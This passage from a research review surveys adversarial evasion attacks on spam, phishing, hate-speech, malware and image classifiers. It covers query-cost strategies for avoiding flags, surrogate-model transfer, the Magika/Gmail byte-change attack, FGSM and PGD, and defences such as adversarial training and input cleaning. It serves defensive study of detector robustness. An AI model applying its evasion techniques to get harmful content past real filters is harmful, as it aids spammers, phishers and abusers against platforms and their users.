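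These numbers describe AI systems in general. Only 13.7% of the participants worked in cybersecurity, and most of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. Participants could also report only the access they knew about, so an engineer at Proofpoint in 2018 might well have answered that outsiders could not see the filter's scores. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) adapted a model that somebody else had built, and an attacker may be able to obtain that model as the starting point for a surrogate.

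### When a flagged query costs more

Most research on black-box attacks counts every query equally. For a security detector this is unrealistic, because a harmless test post costs the attacker almost nothing, while a flagged one can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose counting the two separately:

cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_flagged)

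Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the detector flags.

The difference matters because many attacks that see only decisions search for the point where the decision changes. Suppose an attacker can blend a harmless picture with a forbidden one in 1,000 steps and wants to find the step at which the detector starts to flag the blend. Halving the range each time takes about ten queries, but about half of them are flagged. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end can take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. The attacker can also take large steps until the first flag, then go back to the last safe point and take small ones. That takes at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. The paper's title comes from the same problem in an old puzzle, which is to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few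 eggs as possible.

| Search method | Queries | Flagged | Cost if a flag adds 10 | Cost if a flag adds 100 | Cost if a flag adds 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | 10 | 5 | **60** | 510 | 50,010 |
| Large steps, then small | 63 | 2 | 83 | **263** | 20,063 |
| One small step at a time | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 1,100 | **11,000** |

*An invented example in which each query has a basic cost of 1. Bold marks the cheapest method. The last two rows assume the longest possible search.*

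In tests, standard image classifiers flagged at least half of the queries in existing attacks, and 84% in one attack. Debenedetti and colleagues' redesigned attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The researchers also tried one redesigned attack on a commercial detector of nude and sexual images, using 200 photographs from a standard collection. It typically needed more queries than the original attack (311 rather than 225), but the detector flagged fewer of them (79 rather than 172).

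The service that Debenedetti and colleagues tested did not punish flagged queries, so they used Meta's published rules to estimate how many accounts an attack would use up on a real platform. Meta restricts an account from posting for one day after seven violations. If the attacker switches accounts at that point, the original attack uses up about 25 accounts per picture and the redesigned one about 12. The redesigned attack makes 93 fewer flagged queries but 86 more queries overall, so it is better for the attacker even if being flagged is no worse than having to make one more query. They guess from the limits that Facebook and Twitter publish that being flagged is really 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad.

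One redesigned attack, however, made only about a third fewer flagged queries than the original, and over 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these stealthy attacks for making millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and looks for attacks with the lowest total cost. The 2023 formula does include unflagged queries, but Debenedetti and colleagues often set their cost to zero. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) raises the opposite concern, that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

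All of these experiments used images, but the same reasoning applies to text. Lowd and Meek's word search starts from a message that the filter barely blocks, so each word tested that doesn't help produces another blocked message. On Perspective's demonstration page, a flagged insult had no consequences for the person testing it.

Training a surrogate doesn't avoid the problem, because the attacker needs the target's outputs for harmful texts as well as harmless ones. The HateBench surrogates were trained on about 5,800 outputs. If 46% of those texts were hateful, as in the whole collection, an attacker who had to post them on a platform with Meta's rules would collect some 2,700 violations and lose nearly 400 accounts. With a public scoring service, the attacker can get outputs without posting the texts or losing those accounts.

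### How closely a surrogate must match

An attacker without any answers from the target has to guess how to train the surrogate. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) faced this problem when they tried to attack commercial models without knowing what data, type of model or mix of classes the companies had used. They therefore measured how much a wrong guess about each would matter.

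They chose three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of pictures through Google and one through Bing. They trained three kinds of neural network on each set, with the smaller class making up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the training pictures, which produced 72 models. They then used each model as a surrogate against every model for the same task, with seven attacks that calculate their changes and six simple alterations such as blurring. They ran almost 13,000 tests.

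The type of network mattered most. One attack designed to transfer succeeded almost every time on pictures of men and women in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions. But most attacks did much worse when the surrogate and the target were different types of network, and some almost never worked. The simple alterations, which need no surrogate, did better than the calculated attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, mostly when the networks differed. An attacker who knows nothing about the target may therefore do as well by covering part of a picture with a black square as by using a poor surrogate.

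When only 20% of the target's training pictures belonged to the smaller class, disguising a picture from that class as one from the larger class was easy, and the reverse was very hard. If this also holds for text, it helps evaders, because harmful items are often the smaller class in training data, as in the Wikipedia comments that Gröndahl and colleagues used.

The evidence on training data is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with the reverse. The comparison shows that some targets are easier to attack than others, but not how much less effective attacks are when the surrogate and target are trained on different data.

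*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the method to five detectors of faked faces, which are binary detectors with real adversaries. The strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time when the surrogate matched the target and 89.8% when it was a different kind of model, a much smaller drop than in the 2023 tests. On pictures from another collection, success fell to 65.1% with a matching type of model and 66.7% with a different one. However, the surrogates and targets had all learned from the same collection, so an attacker who also had to train on different data might do worse.

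In HateBench, attacks developed on surrogates trained on the target's answers got only a third to a half of posts past the target. A spammer with thousands of messages to send can still do well with a low transfer rate, but somebody who needs a particular message to arrive can't rely on it.

### Whether to test against the worst case

The main reason for defenders to test against an attacker who knows everything, even if most attackers guess, is that an attacker's knowledge can improve suddenly. Proofpoint's model, for example, was secret until someone learned about it from email headers.

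*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in Gmail. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file so that it can send the file to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same weights. With full knowledge of the model, the researchers, most of whom worked at Google, made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes in each, and the files still worked. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious document to an account of their own, though they had to get around several other checks to do so.

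Testing against a fully informed attacker also helped the researchers choose a defence. Retraining the private model, so that its weights differed from the public ones, cut the success of a ten-byte attack from 90% to 35%, but an attacker who trained many surrogates could regain most of the lost success. They then added a step that scrambles each file with a secret key before the private model reads it. Against this, an attacker with 512 surrogates had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Gmail now uses this defence. It would fail if the key and the model leaked, but a key is easier to keep secret than a model that Google has already published.

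Raff, Benaroch and Farris, however, argue that most applications may have no immediate need for models that resist evasion attacks, since the available defences are expensive and make models less accurate. This argument applies less well to spam and phishing filters, which face attackers every day. Even so, developers who rely on a worst-case test could wrongly replace a useful filter. For example, one detector in the SpacePhish experiments failed completely only when the attacker could edit its features directly.

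Training a detector to resist strong attacks can make it worse at stopping weak ones. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2023 tests with models trained on altered pictures, a defence called *adversarial training*. In 20.5% of the assessments, the attack succeeded more often against the hardened model than against the ordinary one. Almost three quarters of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than about a fifth of the time against the ordinary model, so the practical damage was often small.

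Hardening also backfired more often when the attacker's surrogate differed from the target. Marchiori and colleagues report each condition's share of all these failures, but some conditions had far more tests than others. Adjusting for the number of tests, hardening backfired in roughly 8% of tests when everything matched and 26% when both network type and class balance differed. A defender who tested only the matched, white-box condition would therefore see only the defence's best results.

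Serrano and colleagues found the same problem in deepfake detectors. Hardening the detectors with one simple attack lowered the average success rate of three attacks from 85.7% to 31.5% when the surrogate and pictures matched the target's. Hardening raised the rate from 53.0% to 66.1% on pictures from the other collection.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examined text classification, malware and networks of hijacked computers. It found that training on unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, could protect a model from realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. A defender therefore still has to test the model against realistic attacks.

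In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe using full access to test more than the classifier. They tried to break machine-learning systems with millions of users at their own organisation. Many weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so testing any single model would have missed them. They also concluded that simple attacks were more likely than finely calculated ones, and just as hard to stop.

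Even with full knowledge of the software and the models, attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several bad inputs. Such a lockout hinders any attacker who has to practise on the live system, however much they know, but not one who can practise on a private copy, as with Chrome's detector. A white-box test is realistic for a detector that its owner distributes, but for one behind several layers on a company's servers it is a precaution against a leak, and the tricks that attackers already use deserve attention first.

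## How the research compares with work on image classifiers

Researchers who test image classifiers usually start with a white-box attacker. They take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and change its pixels slightly until the label is wrong, though a person would see no difference. Some researchers now apply the same methods to spam and phishing detectors, but differences between the two problems affect both the attacks and the defences.

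### Many tiny changes to an image

Researchers limit how far an image attack may change the picture. They measure the change with a *norm*, a single number for its size. A common choice is the largest change to any one pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by about 3% of the full range.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which changes the whole image in one step:

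x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and ε the limit. L is the *loss*, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ L shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, so the formula moves each value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

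*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats FGSM as the one-step case and PGD as the stronger attack.

A linear model shows how such small changes can matter. If it has n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, FGSM shifts its score by ε × m × n. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. With an illustrative average weight of 0.0005 and a limit of 8/255, the shift is

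8/255 × 0.0005 × 150,528 ≈ 2.4

Each input contributes only about 0.000016 to the score, but all the contributions are in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only 0.006 if all the weights were equally large.

A spammer can change the score by the same 2.4 by adding two words with weights of −1.2 each. Getting past real filters took more words, between nine and 149 with Lowd and Meek's best word lists, but each added word was a large change that any reader could see.

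Goodfellow and colleagues also tried FGSM on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel could change by up to 0.25, far more than 8/255, probably because a digit image has only 784 pixels over which to spread the change.

The arithmetic is exact only for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response was less linear in the direction of the FGSM change than in a random direction. FGSM still fools many networks, even though this finding conflicts with the theory behind it.

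### Why the two attacks call for different weights

Suppose two linear models each have 1,000 inputs and weights whose absolute values add up to 100. In the first model, every weight is 0.1. In the second, ten weights are 5 and the rest are about 0.05. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.03 can move either model's score by 3. An attacker who can change only three inputs, by one unit each, can move the first model's score by 0.3 and the second's by 15.

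Spreading the weights evenly therefore helps against a spammer who changes a few words, but it helps against an image attack only if their total also falls. When Lowd and Meek penalised large weights, the spammer needed more words. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that designers of spam filters used even weights as a rule of thumb before 2010, and that later methods with a firmer theoretical basis did significantly better.

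### Spam came first

Dalvi and colleagues studied the evasion of spam filters in 2004, and Lowd and Meek followed in 2005. Christian Szegedy and colleagues' work on images appeared online in December 2013 and at a conference in 2014. Many papers date research on evasion to this later work, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

In 2005, spammers began to put their messages inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read them. Defenders responded by recognising known spam pictures and extracting the text with OCR. Spammers then added noise to the pictures, much like the distortion in CAPTCHAs, and defenders trained classifiers on the pictures' visual features.

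The work of Biggio and colleagues (2013; the online copy is from 2017) links the two lines of research. Earlier in 2013, two members of the team, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, had reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked for only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the detector's complicated calculation protected it. The whole team then showed that an attacker could evade such a detector by following the gradient of its calculation.

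They demonstrated the method on two-class problems, making a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7 and disguising malicious PDF files. The attacker could add elements to a PDF but not safely remove any. The detectors counted about 100 keywords in each file, with thresholds set for a 0.5% false positive rate. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Attacks through a surrogate model trained on only 100 files did almost as well.

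Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Their scores barely changed far from the threshold, so the attacker had no gradient to follow. The attack worked better when it also made the file resemble legitimate files, which showed that the networks had seemed robust partly because the original attack was weak. Researchers working on images have since repeatedly mistaken the failure of a weak attack for robustness.

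Szegedy and colleagues started from a different question. They wanted to understand what neural networks learn, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's label:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Researchers working on image classifiers looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected obvious changes to the object or background, but the changes were almost invisible. The problem closely resembles Lowd and Meek's search for the smallest change that would get a spam message past a filter.

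Biggio and Roli argue that finding the smallest change that fools a model is useful for studying how sensitive the model is, but is the wrong test of its security. A real attacker would rather make as large a change as the limit allows and evade detection by a wide margin. Biggio and Roli recommend raising the limit step by step and plotting how quickly detection falls. One model may do better at small limits and another at large ones, which a single number would not show.

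### What else differs

| | Image classifiers | Spam, phishing and hate-speech detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Pixel values that can change in fine steps | Words, characters and page elements, often just present or absent |
| Limit on the change | Usually that nobody notices it | The item must still sell, steal or hurt |
| Errors that help the attacker | Any wrong label, or one chosen label | Only "harmless" for a harmful item |
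| Original reason for the research | To learn how models generalise | To stop people who were already evading filters |
| Data | Mostly fixed collections | New campaigns and new ordinary mail |
| Benchmarks | Public images and a shared limit | Private, outdated or incomplete collections |

Words can't be adjusted gradually, so a gradient may point to a change that no word can produce. Biggio and colleagues suggest choosing the available change that best matches the gradient's direction. Language models can help by generating changes that also read naturally.

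A spammer has no reason to make a legitimate email look like spam, so a detector mainly needs to resist changes in one direction. It can, for example, look only for signs of abuse and ignore signs that a message is legitimate, as Gröndahl and colleagues suggest. Defenders of image classifiers don't have this option, because a classifier that has to recognise cats, for example, cannot ignore evidence for them.

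Experiments are harder to interpret when the data change over time. If a spam filter misses more spam in June than in May, senders may have learned to evade it, or they may just be advertising something new. Experiments on a fixed set of photographs avoid this problem, but they can't show how long an attack or a defence would last. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews of attacks on network monitoring for ignoring that modern models keep changing.

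Image researchers can easily compare their results. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and two teams that set the same limit on changes to an image are working on the same problem. But phishing pages soon go offline, and a saved screenshot can't show how the site would respond to a visitor. Apruzzese and colleagues add that researchers rarely get access to a complete commercial system and struggle to build a realistic imitation.

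### Whether a change has to be invisible

Gilmer and colleagues asked in 2018 which real attackers would follow the rules of the image experiments, in which the attacker gets a random starting image and can change it only slightly. More than fifty papers on defences used these rules, often citing security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues exempted earlier research on spam from their criticism because it made more realistic assumptions.

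They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| The attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can see | No convincing example found |
| Any change that keeps the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that delivers the payload | Spam or malware |
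| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

People who watch an illegal boxing stream want the pirate to succeed and don't mind a cropped picture or an added border, so the changes a pirate makes to evade detection can be obvious. Similarly, someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over instead of calculating a pattern of stickers.

A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but greatly changes many pixel values. Other changes with the same norm can ruin the picture.

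Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for MNIST digits, which was designed to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It failed every time when they left the digit intact and altered the background without limit. In another test, they drew a random line across the image and needed a median of only six queries to cause an error. Good results against attackers who follow one set of rules are therefore weak evidence that a defence will resist attackers who follow others.

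They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model gets the item wrong. Many defences increase a model's errors on unaltered images, which makes this attack more effective. For a spam filter, the equivalent is the ordinary spam it misses. A filter that resists calculated attacks but misses more ordinary spam could easily leave its users worse off.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagreed with part of it, arguing that the total number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them on other models. FGSM finds errors reliably even though the images it produces are a tiny share of all possible images. One hardened model in the paper made more mistakes on ordinary images, so it was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Spam filters may well meet that condition,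 but the figure assumes that attackers use the attack the model was trained to resist.

Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic science that might help security later. This is a good reason to do the research, but not to treat its results as a measure of security. Two years later, Evtimov and colleagues still found it unclear how the standard rules apply to image systems in use or to other kinds of data.

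### When a list of numbers becomes a real item

In the usual image experiment, the attacker directly changes the numbers that make up the image. Pierazzi and colleagues use two theorems to express how other detectors differ. First, a real item can evade a detector only if some permitted list of features evades it. Second, if such a list exists and the attacker can change every feature by any permitted amount while keeping the item realistic, then a real attack must also exist.

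An attacker can set each pixel of an image independently, but one edit to a web page often changes several features, so some lists of feature values may match no real page. If a proof shows that no feature list evades a phishing detector, then no real page can evade it either. But finding a list that evades it does not prove that a matching page exists. *SpacePhish* replies that an intruder inside the detector doesn't need a page, but this applies to few phishers.

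Pierazzi and colleagues compared eleven attacks on images, sound, text and software. The image attack had no side effects, and neither did the text attack, because it replaced characters or words one at a time. Adding a whole sentence to an email would have side effects. Neither the image nor the text attack explicitly accounted for the defender processing the item first, though a simple clean-up may undo the change to text.

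They then attacked a detector of malicious Android apps, using a collection of about 170,000 apps. Their program copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that stopped it from ever running. With full knowledge of the detector, they evaded detection with every app that the program managed to build, typically within minutes. This success rate excludes attempts that failed because of faults in the software tools.

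The attack also beat a hardened version of the detector with more evenly spread weights, although it had to add more features. The hardened version caught far fewer of the 5,952 unaltered malicious apps in the test, 4,108 (69%) compared with 5,330 (90%) for the original.

### What security researchers chose to study

Apruzzese and colleagues counted 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. The count does not separate images from text, and it leaves out machine-learning conferences. But it shows that very few of these papers studied simpler models, such as logistic regression and random forests, or systems that combine them with neural networks, as Facebook's spam detection does.

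The emphasis on deep learning has also encouraged the use of gradients in attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors because outsiders can't see or query the model and the features depend on one another. Of these reasons, only the dependence between features applies widely to spam, phishing and hate-speech detectors. For example, Chrome's users have a copy of its model, and anyone could query Perspective.

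An attacker may not need gradients. Nasr and colleagues describe one who makes random changes, tests them and keeps the best, which differs from the gradient attack in only one step. Defenders should therefore worry less about whether attackers can compute gradients than about how many versions they can test.

### Phishing detectors that recognise logos

Image attacks apply most directly to phishing detectors that look at a page's appearance, such as Chrome's image classifier. Another kind looks for a known company's logo on a page that is not at the company's address. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, re-examined two of these, PhishIntention and DynaPhish. Both use three neural networks:

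1. An object detector finds logos, buttons and input boxes in a screenshot.
2. A logo matcher compares the logo with 3,061 stored logos. If it recognises the company but the address belongs to someone else, the system reports phishing.
3. A third network judges whether the page asks for a password.

DynaPhish can also search Google for an unfamiliar logo, and enter a made-up password to see whether the site accepts it.

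PhishIntention's developers reported that attacks on its networks almost never succeeded. Their defence rounded the numbers inside each network up to fixed steps. A tiny change to the image then usually leaves these numbers the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. But the network still makes the same kinds of mistakes. Roh and colleagues used the unrounded calculation to work out how to change the image, then tested the altered image on the defended network.

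*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already warned against such defences. It circumvented seven of the nine defences that a major machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Roh and colleagues also found that PhishIntention's developers had programmed one of their test attacks incorrectly, which made the system look more robust than it was.

With the corrected attacks, the object detector found nothing in 95.6% of screenshots. The logo matcher failed to recognise 87.9% of phishing logos, although it had missed about 13% of the phishing pages before the attack. The third network overlooked 84.1% of login pages. It relied heavily on layout, and even classified a blank page as a login page when the researchers gave it the box positions from a real one.

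Fooling one network does not necessarily fool the whole system, so Roh and colleagues also attacked DynaPhish from start to finish.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Detected before | Detected after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide every object on the page | The object detector | 76% | 3% | At least 95% |
| Fool the logo matcher and login-page network | Those two networks | 78% | 33% | At least 58% |
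| Cover half the width of the logo | None | 79% | 48% | At least 39% |

*Detection rates from Roh and colleagues. The success rates follow from their counts and leave out pages that DynaPhish missed from the start.*

The calculated attacks did much better than covering the logo, but covering the logo requires no knowledge of the detector. A partly covered logo also resembles the cropped logos on the real phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. Covering half the logo's height instead of half its width barely helped the attack, perhaps because part of every letter was still visible.

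Roh and colleagues allow noticeable changes to a page because software usually checks pages without a person looking at them. They suggest that a phisher could remove the changes soon after the page loads. The experiments used saved screenshots because the original sites were offline. The researchers assumed that the made-up password would expose every fake login page that reached that stage, so a real attack might succeed more often.

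Slightly blurring the images restored much of the detection. The logo matcher recognised 72.9% of a set of altered logos, up from 1.5%, and the object detector found nothing in only 0.3% of altered screenshots. The detector's score on unaltered screenshots fell from 56.8 to 53.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect. But the attacker in this test had not prepared for the blur. An attacker who accounted for it when calculating the alterations might again evade much of the detection, as Roh and colleagues did with the rounding defence.

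Plain logos with readable text and a single-colour background also resisted the attack better than logos with large symbols. A company could in principle redesign its logo to make it easier to protect, though few are likely to do so.

### Digits and spam side by side

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested both an image classifier and a spam filter. The image classifier was a small neural network that recognised 98.63% of MNIST digits.

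| Limit per pixel (ε) | Correct under FGSM | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

*From Hummel and colleagues.*

Reducing the images to 16 shades of grey raised accuracy under PGD at the 0.15 limit from 32.5% to 46.6%, still less than half the original level.

The spam filter was a DistilBERT model trained on text messages, with 98.75% accuracy. Hummel and colleagues took a few spam messages, replaced some letters with similar-looking characters, added spaces and appended a friendly phrase. The filter did not reclassify any of the messages from spam to legitimate. It had missed one message before the changes, but detected it once letters were replaced. When the researchers normalised the text, the filter missed it again.

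Hummel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on the type of data. Their experiment can't establish this because they didn't attack the two models equally hard. The image attacks used full knowledge of the model to calculate every change, while the spam edits were fixed in advance without regard to the filter. In other tests, attackers who adapted their changes to a text detector got most items past it, as the synonym attacks in HateBench did. The result mainly shows that a few standard edits may not fool a modern spam filter.

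### Which defences carry over to text

Adversarial training carries over to text most directly, since a developer can add altered texts to the training data as easily as altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce a network's error rate on FGSM-altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and it also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. Training on digits with random noise barely helped, because random changes seldom push the score far in one direction.

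Hummel and colleagues point to existing tools for text, including HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose changes to letters and words, and TextAttack, which combines ready-made attacks with adversarial training. But results for text have been uneven. Retraining repaired most of the damage from misspellings in Gröndahl and colleagues' tests, but very little in Chai and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that nobody can list all the ways to reword an insult, whereas a limit of 0.3 per pixel defines every change an image attacker may make.

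Cleaning the input can work better for text than for images. If a sender splits "funding" with an invisible character, deleting that character restores the word exactly. Blurring a photograph removes some of the attacker's changes but also some of the original detail, and the software has no standard form to return the photograph to.

*Certification* is harder to carry over from image classifiers. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the model's decision. One method for images, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and takes the most common answer. The blur that Roh and colleagues tested was inspired by this method but has no such proof.

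Chai and colleagues use a similar idea when they average over rewritten posts, but their guarantee is weaker because it depends on how well the language model rewrites each post. A stricter guarantee for text would have to specify the permitted changes, such as replacing up to five words with synonyms from a fixed list. The proof would cover only those changes, so it would not apply if a spammer added a paragraph instead.
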